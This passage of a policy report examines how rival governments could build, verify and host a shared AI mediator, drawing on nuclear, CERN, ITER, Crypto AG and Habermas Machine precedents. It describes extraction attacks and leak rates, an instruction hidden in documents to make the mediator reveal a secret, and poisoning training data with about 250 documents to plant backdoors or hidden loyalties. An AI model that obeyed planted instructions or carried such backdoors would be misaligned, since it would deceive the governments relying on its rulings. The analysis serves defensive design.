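A cap of three questions would have left 125 possible values. With that cap, though, the governments might miss a deal. If China's minimum were 190 and the American maximum were 200, three answers would show only that China's minimum was between 126 and 250. The United States might then offer 160, hear "no" and give up.

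The cap would have to cover every conversation on the subject, or a government could start a new session and ask three more questions. A model that is erased after each session can't keep count, so a separate device would have to do it. The governments could also make every offer binding, which would stop the United States from asking about limits it wouldn't sign. Without a cap, though, the United States could still offer a limit of 1 and raise it one step at a time until China accepted.

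The mediator could also add noise (random errors) to its answers. If it gave the wrong answer a quarter of the time, the United States would need more than 50 questions on average to be nearly sure of China's minimum. But the mediator would also reject a quarter of the offers that China would have accepted. If it chose its errors afresh each time a question was asked, the United States could ask the same question 15 times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 98 per cent of the time.

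Adding the noise once would be safer. Before the talks, the mediator could raise China's minimum by a secret random amount of up to 20 steps and use the new figure throughout. If it raised the minimum from 50 to 63, unlimited questions would reveal only that the true figure was between 43 and 63. But the mediator would then refuse offers from 50 to 62, so the governments would miss a deal that suited both if the most the United States would accept were 60.

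### How often language models leaked secrets

These calculations assume that the mediator gives only the agreed answers. A language model that writes freely might reveal much more. Duddu and He gave three open models documents containing secrets such as names and dates, and had other parties ask questions about the documents. Some questions were ordinary, some were attacks designed to extract the secrets, and some asked the model to describe the secrets or spell them out. The researchers retrained the models to resist leaking, then added a second model that checked every answer and rewrote any that revealed a secret.

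The table gives the range across the three models for how often an answer leaked a secret, including in paraphrase:

| Defence | Ordinary questions | Attacks | Indirect requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–2% | 59–100% | 49–66% |
| Retraining | 6–12% | 12–21% | 19–34% |
| Retraining and checking | 0–2% | 1–3% | 2–5% |

The defences helped a great deal, but a government could keep trying. If each attack independently had a 3 per cent chance of success, 23 attacks would give it an even chance of at least one leak. Retraining could also increase leaks. In a separate test with a database, it raised one model's leak rate on indirect requests from 67 to 89 per cent. Checking then reduced the rate to 5 per cent.

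The real rates could be higher, because Duddu and He counted only secrets that an automatic tool had labelled, and such a tool might miss a secret like a willingness to accept a lower limit. The model that judged whether an answer leaked was the same kind as the one that checked the answers, so both could miss the same leaks. The tested models had only 7 to 9 billion weights, and a much larger model might behave differently.

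Restricting the mediator to "yes" or "no" would stop it from writing out a name. But a government could hide an instruction in its documents telling the mediator to say "yes" if the rival's minimum was above 500. The governments would therefore have to restrict the system's inputs as well as its outputs.

### Whether better monitoring means more spying

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argues that improvements in monitoring could make an agreement harder to reach. He considers a treaty under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. More access would give each state more assurance but also expose more secrets. With better analysis, each state could catch more violations but also infer more from the same data. Even a series of bare compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combined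 them with satellite images and records of power use.

A state would also have to consider what future AI systems could infer from stored data, so it might release less. That would leave its rival with more doubt, which opponents of the treaty could use to demand more access. Those demands would again increase the fear of spying.

The nuclear cases partly support this argument. Under the Trilateral Initiative, confirming a warhead's model would have put more secrets at risk, and in the British exercise, secrecy left the inspectors uncertain. Persbo and Bjorningstad argue that certainty might require opening the weapon, which would give away its design, so inspectors have to accept some uncertainty.

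An inspector can sometimes gain more assurance without the host disclosing more. In the zero-knowledge protocol, five rounds raise confidence from 50 to about 97 per cent, and an honest host still reveals nothing about the warhead's design. Daley accepts that, under stated assumptions, such a protocol can limit what it reveals.

Restricting the system's answers also limits what better analysis can extract from them. Twelve monthly yes-or-no reports can distinguish at most 4,096 possibilities, and a rival that expected twelve reports of "compliant" learns very little from receiving them. Erasing the inputs would leave no stored records for a future system to study. Daley's warning applies more strongly to raw records and to clues that a state can gather without the system, such as satellite images.

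The cycle he describes would be hardest to avoid after a report of a breach. The accused state would demand the evidence, its rival would want details, and they would end up disputing the records the system had kept secret. The treaty could specify beforehand which records the accused state must open, and to whom.

Rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements for the intensity of their verification. The three highest scores went to treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. The researchers attribute this to both sides having equal reason and ability to demand checks. The scores are rough, since they came from a two-day research event and depend on weights the researchers chose. An American lead in AI might remove the symmetry that made those treaties possible.

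Daley recommends that the inspected state be able to verify what a monitor collected, kept and disclosed, and that experts test how much the monitor leaks under repeated questioning. For a shared AI, each government could give a test copy an invented secret and let the other's experts try to extract it with any question the treaty would allow. If the experts succeeded, the governments could fix the leak before either entrusted the system with a real secret.

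## Joint construction and the precedents of CERN, ITER and the space station

Britain and Norway built their radiation detector together, and the United States and China could try to build a shared AI the same way, with each country's own engineers taking part. The best-known precedents for building something with a rival come from physics and space.

### CERN's break with Russia

European governments founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* bars it from work for military requirements and requires it to make its results generally available. CERN had 25 member states in October 2026, according to TV3.lt's *Sinkevičius ir ministrai su CERN vadovu aptarė Lietuvos siekį*.

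Russia was an observer at CERN rather than a member, and worked with it under five-year agreements. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes worked there before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They helped design, build and run the detectors. Parts of one detector were made from more than a million brass shell casings that the Soviet navy had stored since the Second World War.

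CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. In December 2023 its council, made up of government representatives, decided to end cooperation with Russia when their agreement expired on 30 November 2024. The agreements ran for five years and renewed automatically unless either side gave six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Russian scientists could stay if they worked for an institute outside Russia, and about 90 found such posts.

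The break left CERN and its partners to cover running costs of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year and planned equipment worth 50 million francs. CERN could afford this on its annual budget of more than a billion francs. Its research director thought colleagues had successfully taken over most of the Russians' tasks, though some science might suffer.

CERN still works with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna, near Moscow, which has several member countries but gets nearly 80 per cent of its budget from Russia. Ukraine's delegate objected that some of the institute's research has military uses. In June 2024 CERN's council fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to exclude the institute. Many countries abstained, and only Hungary clearly opposed exclusion, according to Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia*.

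### ITER's rule against expulsion

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France intended to show that nuclear fusion could be a practical source of energy. It grew out of American and Soviet talks in the 1980s. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea. All seven share the results but keep fusion research for nuclear weapons out of the project.

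ITER's members contribute mostly finished parts instead of money. Europe covers 45.6 per cent of the construction costs and Russia 9.1 per cent, according to Digi24's *Moscova rămâne în proiectul ITER, în ciuda sancțiunilor europene*. Russia's parts include one of the large magnet coils and the gyrotrons, devices that heat the fuel with electromagnetic waves. South Korea made four of the nine sectors of the reactor's steel vessel, and Europe made the other five.

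A member can leave ITER, but the others can't expel it. Russia therefore stayed after 2022, even as the European Union shut it out of other research programmes. In June 2026 ITER signed a cooperation agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute, and in July the Russian science minister visited the site, according to Realtid's *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*.

European Pravda's *Почему РФ сохраняет сотрудничество с европейцами в ядерной сфере* (2026) summarises the argument of Olena Lapenko of DiXi Group, a Ukrainian think tank, that ITER has become a loophole in the sanctions that gives Russia access to technology with possible military uses. She thinks CERN's decision shows that the obstacle is a lack of political will, not the law. But CERN only had to let an agreement expire, whereas ITER's members would have to find a way around their own treaty and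 replace the parts Russia supplies.

ITER is also very late. By July 2026 engineers had installed six of the nine vessel modules, and the last should follow in mid-2027. The first experiments with hydrogen and deuterium are due in 2034, and those with the full fuel mixture in 2039, according to Channel 24's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*. Faulty parts caused some of the delay. After a helium leak test in 2021, engineers found cracks up to 2.2 millimetres deep in cooling pipes and decided to replace about 23 kilometres of piping. Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* puts the cost of the delay at about €5 billion.

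### The space station's two halves

The International Space Station is a partnership between the space agencies of the United States, Russia, Europe, Canada and Japan. Crews have lived on it since 2000. The European Space Agency has estimated the station's total cost at about €100 billion.

The American and Russian segments of the space station depend on each other. American solar panels supply most of the electricity, and American gyroscopes keep the station pointing the right way. Russian engines raise its orbit, which air resistance slowly lowers, and take over from the gyroscopes when they reach their limit. The partners exchange the technical data the joint work requires, but don't have to share everything they know about building rockets.

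This dependence caused problems from the start. Russia was short of money and delivered its main living module about two years late, so NASA paid for a backup propulsion unit in case the module never arrived. After the invasion of Ukraine, Dmitry Rogozin, then head of the Russian space agency, asked who would stop the station from falling on America or Europe if sanctions ended cooperation. His successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. Any partner can withdraw with a year's notice, but in 2023 Russia committed to stay until 2028 and the other partners until 2030. American cargo ships can now raise the station's orbit too, so the United States depends less on Russia.

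China has never been a partner in the International Space Station. In 2011 the US Congress passed the Wolf Amendment, which bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China without special approval. China was already planning its own space station, Tiangong, and finished building it in 2022.

### Intelsat and its Soviet rival

Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, kept out the Soviet Union, the main rival of the United States. The United States founded it in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.

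Intelsat's members invested money and received satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information. Armed forces ran separate, secret systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent, so it could block any decision. But important decisions needed another 12.5 per cent, so it couldn't make those alone. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, five years after its founding. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 per cent, and in 2001 Intelsat became a private company.

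The United States had avoided negotiating through the United Nations partly because it feared the Soviet Union would cause delays. The Soviet Union launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Soviet satellite technology lagged, and most of the country's long-distance communications were domestic. China is much stronger in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellites, so a project that excluded it would probably face a serious competitor.

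Intelsat's voting rules wouldn't suit a shared AI either. China would be unlikely to accept an American majority, and if each country had half the votes, either could block every decision. Forethought thinks an AGI project would be most feasible with few members, perhaps only the United States and close allies, though it accepts that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

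CERN, ITER and the space station produced things with little direct military value, or kept the military side separate. Either would be hard with a frontier model, because a model that can analyse a data centre's records might also help plan an attack on the centre. As with open weights, the problem would be smaller if the two states started from a model that was already public.

Partners could also inspect most of what the others supplied. ITER's engineers, for example, could find a leak in a pipe by pumping helium through it. Nobody can test an AI model's weights this way, because no design specifies what each value should be. Partners in a joint AI project could instead inspect the training data, the code and the copies of the model saved during training.

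The space station lasted partly because neither side could easily run it alone. A finished AI model creates no such dependence, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them, and a state that left with a copy would still have a working system. The governments could create some dependence, for example by splitting the key that unlocks the approved copy, but that concerns who controls the model after it is built.

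How much dependence matters is hard to judge from CERN and ITER, because CERN could both replace Russia and legally end the agreement, while ITER would have struggled to do either. Their different decisions therefore can't show whether the hardware or the rules mattered more. Dependence also lets each partner threaten the others, as Rogozin's question showed. Requiring both governments to approve chip updates would do the same.

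### A joint training run, step by step

Suppose American and Chinese engineers train an AI system to verify a treaty, working together in a data centre that both countries guard. They have agreed on the aim to give it.

They begin with the data. Each country brings half of a collection of ten billion documents, and one slips in 250 meant to plant a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to do this at every model size they tested. The other side can search the whole collection with software, but people can read only a small part. A random sample of a million documents would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of including any of the 250, and the reader would still have to recognise it. Discarding half of each country's documents at random wouldn't help much, because the attacker could plant 500. But a state can already poison public web pages without joining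 the project. Joining gives it some extra opportunity to tamper, but also lets its rival inspect much more.

The code is easier to read, but reading it isn't always enough. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. After more than two years of mostly useful work, Jia Tan planted a backdoor and hid part of it in files that looked like test data. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in 2024 after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. An attacker on a joint AI project could be just as patient. The two teams could require an engineer from each country to approve every change. They could then build the program separately from the same source and compare the results.

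Both sides should also contribute to the random numbers that training uses, so that neither can choose them to plant a backdoor.

The machines would probably use American chips. Chinese engineers could watch the room but couldn't see inside the chips, and a rigged chip or driver could alter the weights during training. To check for this, China could repeat randomly chosen stretches of the training on its own chips, with the same costs and rounding problems as checking an open model. The country hosting the data centre would also have the best chance to steal the weights.

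Fine-tuning may be the most tempting step to attack, but its data can be small enough to read in full. Twenty people could read 100,000 examples in about a month at two minutes each. The whole set could still be biased even if each example looked fair, for instance if most of the harmless irregularities came from American data centres. The engineers could reduce this risk by including a second copy of every example with the countries swapped, and by having graders from both countries score the same answers without knowing which country each answer favoured.

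A member of the joint team could leak a government's secret test cases, so each government should hide its own even from its engineers on the project. Testers with direct access to the model could also tamper with it, so they should work on a copy that the team deletes afterwards.

Someone could swap the model that passed for a different file at release, so both teams should compare the model's hash before testing and again before anyone leaves the building.

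Building the system jointly wouldn't benefit both sides equally. Suppose China sees a 20 per cent chance that the United States would plant a hidden loyalty if it built the system alone. If having Chinese engineers present would prevent or expose half of such attempts, China's risk would fall to 10 per cent. But the United States would face almost no risk of a Chinese loyalty in a system it built alone, and might face a 10 per cent risk in a joint one. The United States would have little reason to accept a joint project unless China refused to use an American system.

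### Two models instead of one

The space station suggests another design, in which each country builds its own part and the parts join at a simple connection. The United States and China could each build a complete verifier. A small program that both countries can read would compare the two findings and issue a ruling only if they matched. A hidden loyalty in one model could block a ruling but couldn't force a false one through.

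The design needs a rule for cases where the two models disagree. If the default were "no breach", the United States could protect American firms by building a model that never reports a breach by them. If the default were "breach", a finding by either country's model would be enough to convict the other country. The governments could instead agree that people will inspect whenever the models disagree. This would cost more, and a state could cause needless inspections by rigging its own model. But neither side would have to trust a model built by the other, and their engineers wouldn't have to share methods.

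Two models can also make the same mistake. Both may have learned from the same web pages, and someone who poisoned those pages could plant the same backdoor in each.

### Which research rivals could share

Rivals could also limit their joint work to the tools for checking AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in each of four research areas would advance dangerous AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to cause harm.

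Bucknall and colleagues judged research into verification, such as ways to check how much computation a training run used, to be one of the two easiest areas to share. Verification mostly confirms claims that someone has already made, so it needn't reveal much about how to build a better model. However, a partner could plant a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance later. To guard against this, they suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

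The other is writing protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. Partners can do this without access to each other's systems and without revealing secrets, but a country can still try to shape a standard to its own advantage.

Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked harder. A partner could plant a backdoor in shared machines or use them for a harmful project. Evaluators often look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and these techniques can be useful to a rival. For instance, asking models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks. Joint testing may also require access to the models themselves.

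A joint training run would combine shared machines with access to the model, so by this analysis it belongs with the harder kinds of cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues didn't assess such a project directly, and their rankings rest on judgement, not experiments. They don't conclude that rivals should avoid the harder areas, but their reasoning suggests building verification instruments together first. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare methods of verification.

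Rivals have also shared safety technology without building anything together. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do this because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. In the same way, an American laboratory could publish a method for finding backdoors in AI systems.

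### The espionage objection

The most obvious objection to building AI with an adversary is that the adversary's engineers could steal the technology. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader argued that stopping the technology from spreading would be hard or impossible in a project with many countries, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, and leaves agreements with adversaries until the last of five phases.

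Past cooperation in technology partly supports this fear. American firms set up joint ventures in China to reach its market and hire its engineers, and these ventures also significantly boosted the Chinese technology industry, according to Bucknall and colleagues. But knowledge also flowed the other way. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's research lab in China introduced residual networks, a design that made very deep neural networks much easier to train, and developers around the world adopted it.

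The objection is strongest against a joint frontier project, because the model, the training methods and the engineers' experience would be valuable to a rival. Keeping the rival out wouldn't guarantee security, though. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop criminal groups or disloyal employees, let alone a leading state's spies.

The loss would be smaller if the two countries built a mediator from a public model. They could use data and methods that both already had, work on machines with no connection to either country's laboratories, and assign engineers who had never worked on secret projects. But those engineers would know less about the newest ways to hide a backdoor, so each government would still need its best experts to examine the finished system at home.

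## Custody by a neutral state or an international organization

If a jointly built system ran in an American or Chinese data centre, one of the two rivals would have custody of it, meaning physical and legal control of the machines, weights, keys and updates. The two governments could instead give custody to a neutral state or an international organization.

### What a custodian controls

Custody combines several powers, and a custodian could use any of them to favour one side:

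| Power | How a custodian could favour one side | Would the other side notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the machines | Let one side's technicians copy the weights or tamper with the hardware | Perhaps not, unless it had guards there |
| Holding the keys | Unlock stored secrets for one side, or sign a false ruling | A re-run would expose a false ruling, but not a leak |
| Approving updates | Accept a change that helps one side, or block a repair | Hashes would reveal a secret change, but not a bias in an approved one |
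| Keeping logs | Pass on one side's questions, or delete signs of tampering | It would notice deletions if it held hashes of the logs, but not leaks |
| Granting access | Refuse or delay one side's requests | Yes |
| Shutting down | Stop the system just before it reports a breach | Yes, though the motive might be unclear |

Mutual audits would catch a custodian that swapped the model or forged a ruling. They would be less effective against leaks, because copying a secret doesn't change any ruling. They also couldn't stop a custodian from openly cutting off one side's access. The two governments would therefore want to limit these powers as much as possible, starting with the custodian's control of the keys.

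### Splitting the keys

Suppose engineers encrypt the system's weights with a four-digit key (real keys are much longer). The United States secretly picks the number 2,846 and China secretly picks 4,545. The machine adds them, dropping any fifth digit, and uses the result, 7,391, as the key. Neither state can work out the key from its own number, because the other number could be anything.

This gives each state a veto. If the system needed restarting just before it ruled on an American firm, the United States could refuse to enter its number.

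A third holder could break the deadlock. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that any two of three holders can recover it. In a simple example, the key is 7, the starting height of a straight line on a graph that rises by 3 with each step. The United States gets the line's height after one step (10), China gets the height after two (13), and Switzerland gets the height after three (16). Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to 7. One point isn't enough, because many lines pass through it. Real systems use remainders from division by a large prime number, so a single share reveals nothing about the key.

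If any two of the three shares are enough to open the system, Switzerland decides every dispute between the United States and China, because the side it joins gets its way. Both countries would have a reason to pressure Switzerland, or to steal its share and open the system alone. Requiring all three shares would avoid this, but Switzerland would then have a veto, like the other two.

The governments could set different rules for updating and restarting the system. Updates could require both states' shares, so that nobody could change the system over either state's objection. A restart could require any two of the three shares, so that a state expecting a bad ruling couldn't keep the system locked by itself. If the states disagreed about a restart, Switzerland could decide whether the approved system ran, but it couldn't help one side replace the system.

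Split keys don't stop the host from cutting the power. Someone with access to the hardware might also be able to copy the complete key from memory while the system is running.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, used Switzerland's neutrality to sell encryption machines to more than 100 countries, according to Swissinfo. But in the 1970s American intelligence agencies and the German foreign intelligence service became the company's joint owners, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Fall Crypto AG* (2021). The company exported machines with weak encryption, so its secret owners could read customers' messages.

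Swiss intelligence began learning about the weak machines in 1993 and later worked with American agencies so that it could read foreign messages itself. Its directors didn't tell a defence minister until August 2019. A Swiss government could therefore have promised in good faith to keep a shared AI neutral, without knowing that its own intelligence service was helping one side.

The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair concluded that Swiss law lets Swiss and foreign intelligence services jointly use a Swiss company to spy on other countries, though the Swiss service must inform its political leaders. A treaty that placed a shared AI in Switzerland would need an exception to that law.

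The Swiss Federal Council wrote that the affair hadn't damaged the credibility of Swiss foreign policy, because other states had hardly reacted. Their limited reaction is weak evidence that they still trusted Swiss equipment, since governments that stopped relying on it would have had little reason to say so.

### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created UNSCOM, a commission to oversee the destruction of Iraq's forbidden weapons. Its inspectors were supposed to work for the UN, not for their own governments. In 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending pictures from cameras at distant sites to Baghdad by radio. Gellman (1999) reported in The Washington Post that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the stations to intercept Iraqi military communications, most of which had nothing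 to do with forbidden weapons.

American officials told neither of the two diplomats who led UNSCOM in those years, though the CIA reportedly told their American deputy. Officials had considered the risk of discrediting arms inspections but thought discovery was unlikely. UNSCOM's director of operations, an American colonel, clashed with the system's designer, who disclosed little about his work. Washington eventually recalled the colonel.

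Gellman relied on documents and anonymous officials, and the US government would neither confirm nor deny the story. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM when it installed the relays, doubted the story because Iraqi agents were always taking the stations apart and should have found the antennas. If the story is true, Iraq missed the antennas even though it was suspicious and had access to the equipment. Chinese inspectors might likewise miss a modification to an American computer.

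Iraq had already barred the inspectors after American and British air strikes in December 1998. The spying reports then gave Iraq and UNSCOM's other critics a stronger argument against letting them return. According to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a UN panel recommended in March 1999 that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments. The custodian of a shared AI should probably follow the same rule, since a government that lends staff can withdraw anyone who asks awkward questions.

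### Swift and the law of its host

A custodian can also favour one side openly because the law requires it to. Swift is a cooperative that carries payment instructions between more than 11,000 banks and other organizations. It calls itself neutral, but it is a Belgian company and must obey European Union law. Gex and Vives (2022), in *Sanctions against Russia*, explain that Swift's principle of neutrality prevents it from choosing to impose sanctions. The principle doesn't protect customers from sanctions the EU imposes.

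After Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU prohibited Swift from serving certain Russian banks. Swift disconnected seven of them on 12 March 2022, and more followed in June, according to Swift (2022). Swift disconnects a bank by deleting the bank's code from its register, so that the bank can't send or receive messages.

Russia's central bank, like China's, belonged to Swift's oversight forum. But the forum exists to share information, so membership gave Russia no way to block the decision. China would need more than a seat on a similar committee to protect its access to a shared AI.

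Swift has also cut off banks without citing a legal order. It suspended some Iranian banks in November 2018, the month the United States restored sanctions on Iran's banking sector. Swift called the suspension regrettable and said it was protecting the stability of the financial system. A treaty could exempt a shared AI from the host's sanctions law, but the exemption would have to hold even if another power threatened to punish the host.

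### Russia's refusal of Switzerland

In 2022 Switzerland offered to represent Ukraine's interests in Russia and Russia's interests in Ukraine. This would have made it a protecting power, a state that handles consular work and messages for countries that have broken off relations. Russia refused, and its foreign ministry said Switzerland had lost its neutral status by supporting Ukraine's government and imposing sanctions, according to DW's *Moscow* (2022). Switzerland had adopted nearly all of the EU's sanctions against Russia.

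Switzerland still considered itself neutral, but a go-between needs both sides to agree, and Russia refused its offer over Ukraine. At the time, Switzerland was still representing Russia in Georgia and Georgia in Russia, according to DW, so Russia had evidently not rejected it for every purpose.

Rival states that shared an AI would have to consider what its host might do in a crisis between them. If China attacked Taiwan and the host joined Western sanctions, China might reject the system's rulings just when the two governments most needed a mediator.

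### Why some arrangements have lasted

Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980. When war forced it to close its embassy in Tehran in March 2026, the ambassador and the last five Swiss staff left, but Switzerland kept a line of communication open between the two governments, according to The Straits Times' *Switzerland closes Tehran embassy but maintains ‘open line’ between US and Iran*.

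This arrangement has lasted partly because Switzerland has little power over either side. It passes on messages and handles passports and similar matters, and both governments can use other intermediaries. In June 2026, for example, Iran and the United States held talks in Switzerland with Qatar and Pakistan as mediators, according to Swissinfo's *Iran, US to pursue technical talks in Switzerland* (2026). Similarly, the host of a shared AI wouldn't have to hold its keys or interpret its rulings.

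Staying acceptable to both sides can also limit a state's own foreign policy. Swissinfo's *Debate flares over Swiss protecting power mandate in Iran* quotes Franziska Roth, a Swiss senator, who argues that the mandate led Switzerland to hold back from some EU sanctions on Iran. A state that hosted a shared AI might similarly have to stay out of disputes in which it would otherwise take a side.

The IAEA has more intrusive powers. In 2024 it applied safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, in 190 states. States have accepted these checks partly because they keep their uranium and reactors, while the agency inspects and reports. Under the IAEA's model agreement, a state can ask inspectors to study sensitive designs on its own premises instead of taking copies away. It can also object to a particular inspector, and the agency must then propose another. If repeated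 refusals obstruct inspections, the agency's board can consider the matter.

The United States and China have accepted much less IAEA inspection than states without nuclear weapons. For them and the three other nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency's safeguards conclusions cover only selected facilities. The IAEA's wide membership therefore doesn't show that these two governments would open their most sensitive sites.

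A state can also refuse to let inspectors in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran hasn't admitted them to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, not far below the 90 per cent needed for a bomb. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that in November 2026 the agency couldn't conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use.

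When inspections stop, other governments at least know it, whereas Crypto AG's customers kept sending secrets through its machines without knowing that they were no longer protected. A shared AI that loses access to a data centre should likewise make the loss known by reporting that it can't tell whether there was a breach. It should never default to "no breach".

### Possible hosts

Switzerland has long hosted international talks, including the first government talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in 2024. But the country's handling of Crypto AG and its sanctions on Russia would give China reasons to hesitate about Swiss custody.

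Singapore has close ties with both countries, and it hosted the 2018 summit between President Trump and Kim Jong Un of North Korea. But it lets American ships and aircraft use its bases, and it imposed its own sanctions on Russia in 2022. If one copy of the system ran in Switzerland and another in Singapore, neither host could cut off a user on its own, but spies would have two buildings to attack instead of one.

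China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Its foreign ministry repeated this in September 2026 while welcoming direct talks with Washington, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The United States has opposed this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. A mediator for two countries would be a much narrower project, but Washington might still refuse to put it under the UN.

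If the Security Council supervised the system, the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto the Council's decisions. A separate international organization could own the system instead, as Intelsat owned its satellites, but the machines would still be on some country's territory. Even the UN depends on its host, the United States, which in 2025 refused visas to Palestinian leaders who wanted to attend the General Assembly in New York.

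The Vatican mediated between Argentina and Chile, but hosting an AI system would be a different job. Wiaterek's *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* proposes that the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences bring together American and Chinese scientists, perhaps every six months, and that the Pope host negotiations between officials. It doesn't propose that the Vatican run an AI. The Vatican has no formal diplomatic relations with China, and a data centre in Vatican City would probably depend on Italy for power and network connections.

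### A custodian that depends on one side

None of these hosts could easily supply everything a shared AI needs. Suppose Switzerland ran an American model on American chips, with American engineers making the repairs. Swiss guards could control who entered the building and Swiss officials could hold a key, but they would have to trust the suppliers about what the model and chips contained. UNSCOM had to trust its suppliers in the same way about what was inside its camera relays.

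The supplier's government could also put pressure on the custodian by withholding parts. Suppose the system has 100 chips, needs 80 to run, and loses 5 per cent of its working chips each year. Without replacements, it would fall below 80 in the fifth year. If the chips needed a software licence from their maker every three months, the United States could stop them much sooner.

The custodian could buy several years' worth of spare parts before the treaty took effect and refuse any chips that need a renewable licence. It could train its own repair staff and let American and Chinese guards watch every repair. Replacing the model would be harder, because few neutral states can build one as capable as the best American and Chinese systems. The custodian could start from a fully open model such as Apertus, which Swiss institutions developed, if that model were good enough for the task.

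A more expensive option is to run the approved model on two sets of machines, one with American chips and one with Chinese chips, and compare their rulings, as in the earlier design with two models. If either country stopped supplying parts, the custodian could keep the system running on the other country's chips but could no longer compare rulings.

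## How opposed groups judge AI mediators

Whoever controls a shared AI, people on both sides still have to accept what it writes. The main experiments on this used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who debate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes these experiments, which involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom.

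### How the Habermas Machine works

Groups typically had five members and considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model turned the opinions into many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank the statements. The system used these predictions in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group.

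The members then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new drafts, and the members ranked those too. Each question took about 15 minutes. Members preferred the revised statement to the original about two times out of three. In a separate test, they also preferred it to revisions that the system wrote without seeing the criticisms, so they weren't just favouring the latest version.

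The election rule uses everyone's full ranking of the drafts, which stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose 60 per cent of people want a compromise and 40 per cent want something else, but the compromise comes in two almost identical versions. If each person had a single vote, the two versions might get 30 per cent each and lose.

Tessler and colleagues trained the system to win as much approval as possible. Kydd's models suggest that nobody should believe a mediator that cares only about agreement. Group members saw the group statement but not each other's opinions, so they couldn't tell whether it misrepresented the others. Two governments would have the same difficulty with anything they told a mediator in confidence.

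### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to mediate. They trained these mediators and promised them a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members compared the human's statement with the AI's, without a round of criticism, and preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time.

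This is a modest advantage over people who weren't professional mediators. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who were not in the groups, also rated the statements. They found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. Those two qualities would probably matter more to rival governments than clarity.

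Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one has a gap of 60 points. The gap grew by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average change equals one such move in every five discussions. The gap didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. Human statements that beat the AI's also seemed to bring people together, so the benefit may come from the procedure rather than the AI.

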